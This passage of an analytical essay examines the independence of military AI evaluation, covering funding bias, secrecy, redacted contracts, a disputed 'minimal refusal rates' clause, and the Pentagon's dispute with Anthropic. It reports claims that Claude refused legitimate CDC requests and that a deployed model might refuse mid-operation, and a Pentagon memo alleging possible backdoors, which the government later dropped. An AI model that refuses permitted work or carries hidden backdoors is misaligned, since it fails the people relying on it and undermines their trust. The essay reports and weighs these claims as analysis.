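Researchers could copy the medical method by collecting published safety evaluations and sorting them by funder. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that this works in medicine because most trial reports declare who paid, and trials of similar treatments are often uniform enough to combine. AI evaluations vary much more in what they test and how. The collection would also lack secret evaluations, over which a military funder has the most control.

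The number of evaluations needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If 60% of evaluations without military funding were favourable, and military funding had the effect Cochrane found for company funding, about 76% of military-funded evaluations would be favourable. Detecting that difference would take about 126 evaluations in each group, or about 560 in each if the effect were half as large. Even then, the difference could exist because military funders chose better systems to test.

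An experiment could avoid that objection. A civilian science agency could recruit laboratories and randomly assign them to two contracts that differed only in who paid the laboratory and decided on renewal. Under one contract, that would be the programme office buying the system, and under the other, an outside body. Every laboratory would receive the same mixture of sound systems and systems with planted faults. Some faults would endanger the army's own soldiers and others would endanger civilians.

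Researchers could then measure separately how funding affects the questions laboratories ask, the way they design tests, and what they report. They would study the questions by letting the laboratories choose some of the tests and recording which ones looked for dangers to civilians. They would study design by checking whether each laboratory's tests were hard enough to reveal the planted faults, and reporting by comparing the raw test records with the final reports.

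The organisers would know which systems were faulty, so they could measure how often each group passed an unsafe one. In the earlier invented example, the careful assessor passed 20% of unsafe systems and the customer-friendly one passed 60%. By the same formula, detecting a gap that large would take about 20 faulty systems in each group, while detecting a gap between pass rates of 20% and 30% would take about 290. These figures assume that the verdicts are independent. If a laboratory makes the same mistake on every system, testing it on more systems adds little information, so the organisers would need many laboratories as well as many systems.

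An outside team could test whether military grants change the questions researchers ask by comparing academics who narrowly won a Pentagon grant with those who narrowly missed one. The Pentagon's research agencies presumably keep the reviewers' scores needed to identify them. The two groups should have been similar beforehand, so if only the winners' later papers moved towards military problems, the money would be the most likely cause. The calls for proposals cannot show whether grants have this effect.

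The Pentagon would have to cooperate with either study. In the experiment, the renewals would also have to be real and worth enough money to tempt a laboratory.

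## Whether outsiders can check work done in secret

Cochrane's reviewers could measure how company funding affects medical research because they had thousands of published trials to compare. Much military research is never published in a journal, so other laboratories can't repeat the tests, specialists can't criticise the methods, and nobody outside knows how many studies were done.

Secret research may have no second team to check it and few people able to criticise it. For example, a team might report that a targeting model is right 99% of the time when some of the test images had also been used to train it. A second team with fresh images would probably notice the problem. Parnas published his argument against the missile shield, so any programmer could look for a flaw in it, and the Eastport panel publicly disagreed with him. But only people with clearances can criticise a secret evaluation,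 and many of them work for the customer or its suppliers.

The studies that nobody releases may do the most to mislead readers. In the invented example from earlier, a "safe" verdict from the careful assessor raised a reader's confidence in a system from 70% to about 92%. That assumed the reader would also have heard about an "unsafe" verdict. Suppose instead that the customer secretly hires five careful assessors, whose mistakes are independent, and releases one favourable report if it gets any. A safe system will almost always earn at least one. For an unsafe system, the chance is:

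1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

The released report should therefore multiply the reader's odds of safety by about 1.5 instead of 4.75, which raises their confidence only to about 78%, even though all five assessors did careful work and everything in the report is true.

Some secrecy is justified, since an enemy who knew a model's weaknesses could exploit them. But American rules let the Pentagon withhold much more than these weaknesses from the public.

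### What researchers may publish

In 1976, a report by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board set off a long debate in Washington over restraints on scientific communication. The presidents of several large research universities argued that the government should classify any information it had a legitimate need to protect, according to a history by LSUHSC, a health sciences university in Louisiana. The Reagan administration took that approach in a September 1985 directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, usually known as NSDD 189.

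Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency should use classification and decide whether to do so before it awards the grant. This makes it harder for an agency to hide a result because it is embarrassing, although agencies must also review existing grants periodically. The Physics Today editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone but cautioned that it would have to be judged by how it worked in practice.

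Twenty-three years later, the Department of Defense restated the policy to its acquisition chiefs in the memo *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008). The Association of American Universities publicised it under the title *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The reminder suggests that some contracting offices had been adding restrictions anyway.

The directive protects only fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The definition excludes industrial development, design, production and "product utilization". Stanford tells its researchers that work with limits on dissemination, or on access by foreign nationals, does not qualify. A university that accepts a limit on publication therefore also loses the directive's protection for that work.

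A study of why image-recognition models fail in dust would normally count as fundamental research. A test of whether one company's model can find targets in an army's drone footage looks more like product utilization. The directive therefore protects such tests least, even though they are the ones people living near the targets would most want to see.

Information can also stay secret without being classified. A standard clause for defence contracts, *Disclosure of Information* (2016), forbids a contractor to give outsiders any unclassified information about the contract or a related programme. There are exceptions for information that is already public and for releases approved in writing by the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. The contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before the release, and the clause does not require the officer to show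 harm to national security to refuse it.

The other exception is for fundamental research. The contracting officer has to determine in writing that the project qualifies, and a project can't qualify if it involves sensitive information that the Pentagon requires contractors to protect. The Pentagon expects the university and the contracting officer to settle this at the proposal stage. A university that does so can publish any findings without asking permission, but if it starts work without the determination, it has to ask the Pentagon after the results are in.

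The standard clause may not apply to the AI companies' 2025 agreements, which were "other transactions" rather than ordinary contracts. Those agreements could contain stricter or looser terms.

### Four hundred pages of contracts

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but agencies may black out material for several reasons. The Intercept sued under the act for the 2025 agreements, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages.

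The pages described a much closer relationship than the Pentagon had announced. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join the Pentagon in "tabletop exercises", which are simulations of real situations. Google was to brief the military on adversaries' AI tactics and lead seminars on "responsible AI". Later versions of the agreements added products or services for the companies to deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. As a result, a reader can't tell whether the missing text describes a safety test or a new way to choose targets.

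Drawing conclusions from what the pages leave out is also risky. The Intercept found no counterpart to OpenAI's blacked-out oversight section in the documents about Google or xAI. Those two companies may have agreed to less oversight, but the government had not yet handed over all the equivalent paperwork for classified networks, so such a section could also be in a document that outsiders have not seen.

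The military sometimes withholds this much even about small purchases. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages of Redactions* describes a request for records about $109,490 that the Air Force Research Laboratory paid to Ask Sage, a company that sells generative AI services. The laboratory would not explain the purpose of the work and sent back many fully redacted pages. 404 Media noted that parts of the military can be secretive even when the work is unclassified and the public can use the same models.

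### The disputed clause

The Intercept's collection contains an updated version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003. The company's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the contract defined as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". The public version of ChatGPT, for example, refuses if someone asks it to rank enemy fighters for drone strikes.

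The Intercept had reasons to think this was the signed contract. It had asked only for final documents, and none it received was marked as a draft. A separate page, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to P00003 that day. When the outlet asked whether the document with the clause was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was.

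Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one, but did not say when. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, also promised a full account of the error, then stopped replying.

OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording and removed it after the company rejected it. A company spokesman said OpenAI "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" The Pentagon's spokesman said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with the company.

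This explanation is plausible, because an agency that processes hundreds of pages can easily release the wrong one. Both parties to the contract now give much the same account, but both also have an interest in doing so. OpenAI had publicly promised that its safeguards would restrain the military, and a signed clause calling for as few refusals as possible would have embarrassed it.

None of the released papers settles the dispute. The signature page shows that the two sides agreed to something called P00003, but not its contents. The Pentagon's statement about "active" contracts would be true even if a signed version had contained the phrase and a later version had replaced it. OpenAI's denial rules out that possibility, but the company did not release the contract to support it. The contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading as the disputed one, but all of that section's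 text is blacked out. As of late November 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported the release of a corrected document.

The Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse. Khlaaf took this to mean "little or no safeguards". A milder reading is that the Pentagon wanted fewer pointless refusals, for instance when an army medic asks about the symptoms of nerve gas exposure. The Pentagon did not specify in the document which requests it meant, and a refusal rate alone would not show this.

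Suppose two models each receive the same 10,000 requests, 100 of which break the contract's limits. The first model refuses 95 of those 100 and 1% of the 9,900 permitted requests, or 99, for a total of 194. The second refuses 194 requests at random, so it stops only about two of the forbidden ones. Both models have a refusal rate of about 1.9%, but only the first has working safeguards. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know which requests each model refused, and the Pentagon would probably consider a list of real military requests secret.

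### Silence about testing

The Pentagon has said little about how it checks the models it buys. In 2025, it refused to say how the four companies' models had been tested. Shanahan, the retired general, criticised that silence, saying officials should have promised to work closely with the companies on testing. Such a promise would have given an enemy nothing useful. It would not have shown that the tests were good, but journalists and members of Congress could later have asked whether the Pentagon had kept it.

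A year later, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a 6 July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that neither Congress nor the public had received meaningful details about testing and safeguards. She was writing about the agreements for classified networks announced in May, which she said covered eight companies (DW had counted seven). She wrote that the Pentagon had offered only usage figures as evidence of success. It reported that more than 1.3 million of its employees had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. Those figures show that the tools are popular, but not how often they are wrong.

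Warren asked how the Pentagon compares the accuracy of different companies' models for a given use, and how it validates targeting information that AI produces. She also asked for the full text of all eight contracts, including changes that either side had proposed during negotiations. She wanted answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as practicable. A complete public answer would probably have settled the argument over "minimal refusal rates" two months before it began, because it would have shown both the rejected wording and the final text. Whether or not the Pentagon replied, the contracts were still not public in September, when The Intercept was waiting for more of them.

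Warren is a Democrat who strongly opposes the administration, and in the same letter she called its war in Iran illegal. A reader might therefore discount her account of the Pentagon's motives. But a supporter of the war could ask the same questions about testing, since American troops also depend on the answers.

In October 2026, the Pentagon issued guidance that lets its buyers ask suppliers about a model's training, evaluations and safeguards, depending on the model's use and risk, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The guidance carries out President Trump's order against "woke" AI. It is mainly meant to ensure that language models are accurate and have "ideological neutrality", which here means not slanting their answers rather than staying out of a war. Since suppliers would send this information to the Pentagon, the guidance could improve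 the Pentagon's checks without giving the public any more information.

### Scrutiny without publication

Defenders of secret work can reply that publication is only one way to hold it to account. Other people can examine the evidence on the public's behalf, and officials can release a version without the secrets. Outsiders can learn more from some of these substitutes than from others.

| Substitute | What an outsider can learn | What stays hidden |
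|---|---|---|
| Cleared outside reviewer | Whether someone who did not build or buy the system accepts the evidence | Whether the reviewer saw all of it |
| Inspector general | Whether officials followed their own rules, if an unclassified report comes out | Usually, how well the system works |
| Closed briefing to Congress | Whether elected members who know more are satisfied | What they heard, and what officials left out |
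| Public summary | What a company or agency claims | Whether the evidence supports the claim |

Reviewers with security clearances are the closest equivalent to scientific peers, and the Jasons showed that such reviewers can deliver bad news. But reviewers from outside the government are not always independent, and the public can find it hard to learn whether they are, as Project Meridian, a new Pentagon advisory panel, shows.

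Hegseth set up the panel on 30 September 2026 to recommend future military technology, not to review safety. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) names the panel's leaders as Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril. Musk's SpaceX now includes xAI, one of the Pentagon's AI suppliers. MITRE, which runs the project, said participants would gain no advantage in government purchasing.

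Three watchdog groups sued in November, arguing that the panel was breaking a federal law that requires advisory committees to have balanced membership and, with some exceptions, to open their meetings and records. The case is undecided. On 23 November, Judge Amy Berman Jackson called the panel's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, which it had already promised to do. According to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*, she treated that promise as a request for trust with no way to verify it. She was also concerned about the records held by MITRE, because the court had not seen MITRE's policy on preserving them.

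A court order to keep records does not make them public. But the Pentagon could publish much of what outsiders need to know about a secret review without revealing anything about a weapon, including who chose the reviewers, what shares the reviewers own, and whether they were free to record a disagreement.

Inspectors general look for waste, fraud and abuse inside government departments, and they can usually see secret records. The Secretary of Defense can stop an inquiry into certain sensitive matters to protect national security, but the inspector general then has to tell Congress. An inspector general is well placed to discover that officials skipped a required test, but an auditor may lack the technical skills to judge whether a test was hard enough to expose a targeting model's faults.

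Congress can demand answers that journalists can't, and it can hear secrets in closed sessions. On 20 November 2026, however, President Trump ordered all federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their communications or work with the executive branch, and to withhold any communications that officials consider protected by executive privilege, the doctrine that lets a president keep some deliberations confidential. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding to Congress* (2026) reports that companies must also coordinate their answers with the White House. Companies that disobey could lose their contracts and be barred from new ones, though Higham (2026), in *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*, notes that the penalties are not automatic.

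The White House said the order would stop members of Congress from "harassing private companies". Presidents of both parties have used executive privilege against Congress, but the privilege has limits. For example, a model's error rate is not obviously part of a president's deliberations. Under the order, however, officials decide first what a contractor must withhold, and a contractor that disagrees risks its income.

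The order also weakens the outside reporting line in the earlier example, in which a university laboratory could send its report to a congressional staffer. Because the order is about requests from Congress, it may not cover a report that the contract already requires. But it probably would cover the staffer's follow-up questions, and the laboratory would use its answers to explain that it had too little data or that the programme office had chosen the easy missions.

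Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and will then be able to issue subpoenas, which they could not do when Warren wrote her letter. But court disputes over privilege can take a long time, and the military can keep using a system in the meantime.

Public summaries are easier to produce than the other substitutes, but harder to check. When OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected a principle of "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). This principle is weaker than it may sound, because a commander could be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets. Readers could discover that the contract was looser than OpenAI's public description only because some of the contract's text became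 public.

OpenAI's claim that its deal was safer than Anthropic's was harder still to test, because that meant comparing two contracts that outsiders could not read. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi (2026) tried to compare them that March from public and private sources, but he had none of the wording of Anthropic's original contract. He was confident that Anthropic's engineers had been able to monitor the military's queries, but he could not tell whether the contract guaranteed this or the Pentagon merely allowed it and could have ended it at any time. An agency can also stop issuing summaries altogether, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, has halted publication.

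Even a short summary could help if it counted the unfavourable results. In the example with five careful assessors, a reader who saw one favourable report could not know about the other four verdicts. If the Pentagon had to publish only the number of assessments and passes, "one out of five" would make the reader almost certain that the system was unsafe, and "five out of five" that it was safe. The Pentagon could fairly object that an enemy could use a bad score to choose which system to attack. It could instead publish one total for all the AI systems it assessed in a year, which would show how often it uses systems that failed, but not which ones.

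## Whether evaluators and suppliers can refuse or report bad news

Publishing a count of failed systems would help only if assessors felt free to fail one. A contract or a statute can promise that freedom, but the promise is untested until someone gives the military an answer it does not want. Since 2025, a company, a Pentagon test office, a civilian testing centre and a British research institute have come under pressure from their own governments. They differed in what the government could do to them and in how they could respond.

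### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 had their own version, Claude Gov. Its terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts, describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

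At first, the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the July 2025 agreement. That autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two limits.

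Anthropic's reasons for the limits it proposed were partly about safety. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Dario Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic was reporting an unfavourable finding about its own product at the risk of losing sales.

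Anthropic defended its limit on surveillance with a different kind of argument. It did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The second argument is a judgement about what a democracy should permit, and an AI company has no special authority to make it.

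In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised them, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that would mark it as a danger to national security and keep it out of military work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

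Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Under the president's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, Anthropic's partner on the nuclear filter, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used the company's models. It also sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

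### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's argument begins with who should decide how to fight a war. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the brief that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed in support of the government. The institute argued that these decisions belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. On this view, a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

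Soldiers whose defences failed would be in the same danger whatever the supplier's motives. Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, found it reasonable to fear that a vital defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, in an opinion quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The government pointed to three episodes. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That December, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a military software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás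 Maduro in January 2026, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

Refusals are also hard to rule out by testing. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 1,000, at random, and a military operation involves 500 requests. The chance of at least one refusal during the operation is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39%

A few hundred tests beforehand might well have found nothing wrong.

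In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, that the model might "drift" as the company fed it new data, and that it might contain hidden backdoors. Cancelling Anthropic's contract would not have removed these dangers, because defence contractors had also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

The Pentagon's case had weakened by the time the California court ruled. Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A deployed model does not drift, because the company has to train a new one to replace it. The government backed away from its claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model. A replacement from another company could therefore also refuse a legitimate request during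 an operation.

The three episodes are also less alarming in context. The CDC had been using the commercial version of Claude rather than the government one, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designations, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation. The account of the phone call comes from a declaration Michael made during the lawsuit. If it is accurate, it is the Pentagon's best evidence, since a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But the call would have been to request permission for something the contract ruled out, not for ordinary use.

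The remaining part of the argument is that Anthropic could train its next model to refuse more, but the Pentagon would have a chance to notice. According to Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, the department and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and people's answers, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests. The Pentagon had refused to describe its testing in 2025, so the lawsuit gave outsiders a rare account of it.

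The Pentagon could also have bought from another supplier, and no judge disputed its right to do so. Lawfare, a website on national security law, argued that the government did not need extraordinary powers to stop buying from a supplier. The legal dispute was over whether the government could also label Anthropic a security risk and stop contractors from using Claude in their military work.

### Two statutes and two rulings

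Hegseth relied on two laws with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the two laws' definitions.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
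| Court | US District Court for the Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it. The government's entire rationale was a memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had already announced the ban. In it, he cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the increased risk. But on 4 March, two days after the date on the memo, Michael sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

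She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that section 3252 did not authorize Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. But she left the Pentagon free to choose its AI supplier.

Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the other designation. He reasoned that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and therefore "manipulates" how it works, in the ordinary sense of the word. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but did not think section 4713 required a bad motive. The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing its uses system by system. According to a Mondaq briefing for contractors, the majority treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedures beforehand as a harmless error.

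On free speech, the majority found no connection between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. The Pentagon had done business with the company for years while it spoke publicly about AI safety, and had acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin had concluded from much the same record that the government wanted to make an example of a critic.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. In her view, the statute does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk becoming an official threat to national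 security.

The laws do differ in a way that helps the majority, since section 4713 covers "any person" and not just an adversary. But Henderson's argument was about what kind of conduct counts, and that wording only determines whose conduct does. The majority's reading also has odd consequences. National Law Review points out that it could cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics firm would be a supply chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection.

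Under the majority's reasoning, a company can still report that its model is unfit for a task, provided it leaves the decision to the Pentagon. Anthropic could have published its doubts about autonomous weapons and still signed the contract, but the majority did not protect a refusal to supply the model for that use. Lin's findings are more worrying because they suggest that the government punished the company for speaking as well as for refusing.

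If the Pentagon punishes suppliers who find problems and insist on acting on them, other suppliers may avoid looking for problems. A company that never tests whether its model is fit for autonomous weapons has no awkward result to report and no reason to ask for limits on its use. The Pentagon may then get fewer warnings about the systems it most needs to understand.

Anthropic was better able than most to withstand the punishment. It told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. When the judges declined to suspend the designation in April, they called the potential loss a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" compared with judicial interference in a war. By their September ruling, the company's reported value had risen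 above $900 billion. It went public in November at almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A university laboratory or a small testing firm could not count on investors to make up for losing a government customer, or pay for two lawsuits at once.

Anthropic had less power over the Pentagon. It could withhold its future models, but OpenAI signed a deal for classified networks the same day Trump announced the ban. Amodei had also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier, which made it harder to portray the company as holding the military hostage.

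On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Anthropic's supporters include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected this one to succeed because the full court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

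For now, Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. It is uncertain how far that ban reaches in practice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) noted in October that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

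The two sides publicly disagree about what Anthropic forbids. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and complained that its terms ruled out weapons development. RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, had reported that Anthropic permits weapons development and objects only to the two uses it named in the negotiations.

### The Pentagon's test office

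The statute governing the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation lets the director criticise a weapon without the buyers' approval, a protection that Anthropic lacked. The statute also requires the office to have sufficient professional staff but does not set a number.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. The Institute for Defense Analyses lost its work for the office in the same cuts.

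Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require. He expected the reorganisation to save more than $300 million a year and help the Pentagon get weapons to troops faster. His argument has some merit, since the armed services' own agencies do much of the testing and a second layer of review can duplicate work. Soldiers can also die if equipment that works reaches them late.

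Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless. He said such a small staff might be unable to oversee important programmes properly, and he suspected that Hegseth was reacting to oversight decisions the office had a legal duty to make. The timing and Hegseth's stated reasons do not prove retaliation. But Congress created a separate office because the services' own testers are part of the organisations that want the weapons.

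Staff cuts can do as much damage as a biased assessor, even if every remaining tester is scrupulous. In the earlier invented example, the careful assessor examined 1,000 systems, of which 300 were unsafe, and caught 240 of those. Suppose the staff is halved and can examine only half the systems, chosen at random, and the army puts the rest into service unexamined. The assessor then catches 120 unsafe systems and misses 180, as many as the customer-friendly assessor missed.

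The director's main defence is the annual report to Congress, which could list the programmes the office no longer has enough staff to examine. Congress could then set a minimum number of staff. Without that minimum, a future Secretary can shrink the office again without overruling any of its findings.

### CAISI and the White House

The US government's main centre for testing AI models belongs to the Commerce Department, which does not buy weapons or fight wars. On paper, the centre therefore looks like a more independent assessor of military AI than any office inside the Pentagon. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

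It has nonetheless worked with the military for years. In November 2024, it set up a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, lists founding members including the Pentagon's AI office, the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The members develop tests together, assess risks and try to make models fail in areas including cybersecurity, nuclear and biological dangers, and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

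That month, the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, with evaluators from other parts of government.

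Few outside researchers could get this access, and the specialists on the task force can recognise dangers that a civilian tester would miss. But some of the agencies that help test the models also use models from the same companies. The task force's stated aims include maintaining American leadership in AI, so the centre is not neutral between countries either. It has separately evaluated Chinese models.

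The companies have some power over the centre as well. They take part voluntarily, and a company that disliked a result could refuse to hand over its next model. The centre is also supposed to be the industry's main point of contact in the government, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the firms it tests.

The government's power over the centre has been more visible. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre's director lost the job in April 2026, within days of being hired. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since filled in. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August Congress began asking why.

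The halt removed information even about models with no faults. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has a serious fault, and knows that the centre tests every such model and would publish 80% of the serious faults. If the centre reports nothing, the reader's estimate should fall to about 8%. If the centre has stopped publishing altogether, the estimate should stay at 30%.

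In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's connection to the White House had become closer, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article did not identify. The account is plausible but hard to check, because both spoke anonymously to protect current staff and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

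Critics quoted in the article feared political interference with decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. They also feared that the administration might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. A company with White House connections could then try to get a bad result softened or suppressed without disputing the evidence.

An informal arrangement makes such interference harder to trace. If a formal superior orders a change to a report, there may be a memo that an inspector general or a court can later obtain, but an informal request by phone may leave no record. It took an outside investigation to reveal the American Psychological Association's informal dealings with the Pentagon.

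Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, in which Michael also has a role. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that these appointments treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. They also give Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, a part in the president's wider AI policy. If the force gained influence over the centre's work, a reader might reasonably wonder whether an unfavourable test of Claude was impartial, even if the testers had done nothing wrong.

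There is a serious argument that closer ties to Trump would help the centre, since an independent agency can still accomplish little if it can't afford enough evaluators and decision-makers don't read its reports. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press reported that some people think closer ties could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A tester with the president's attention might find it easier to get a model from a reluctant company, or to persuade the Pentagon to delay a launch.

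But the centre could gain that influence and still publish its results. The government already tests cars and releases the results, even when they are bad for a manufacturer. Congress could increase the centre's budget, give its director a fixed term, and require unclassified summaries, while still letting it brief the White House. So far, the reported closeness has come with a vacant directorship and no published reports, and the extra money is hoped for but not secured.

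### Britain's Alan Turing Institute

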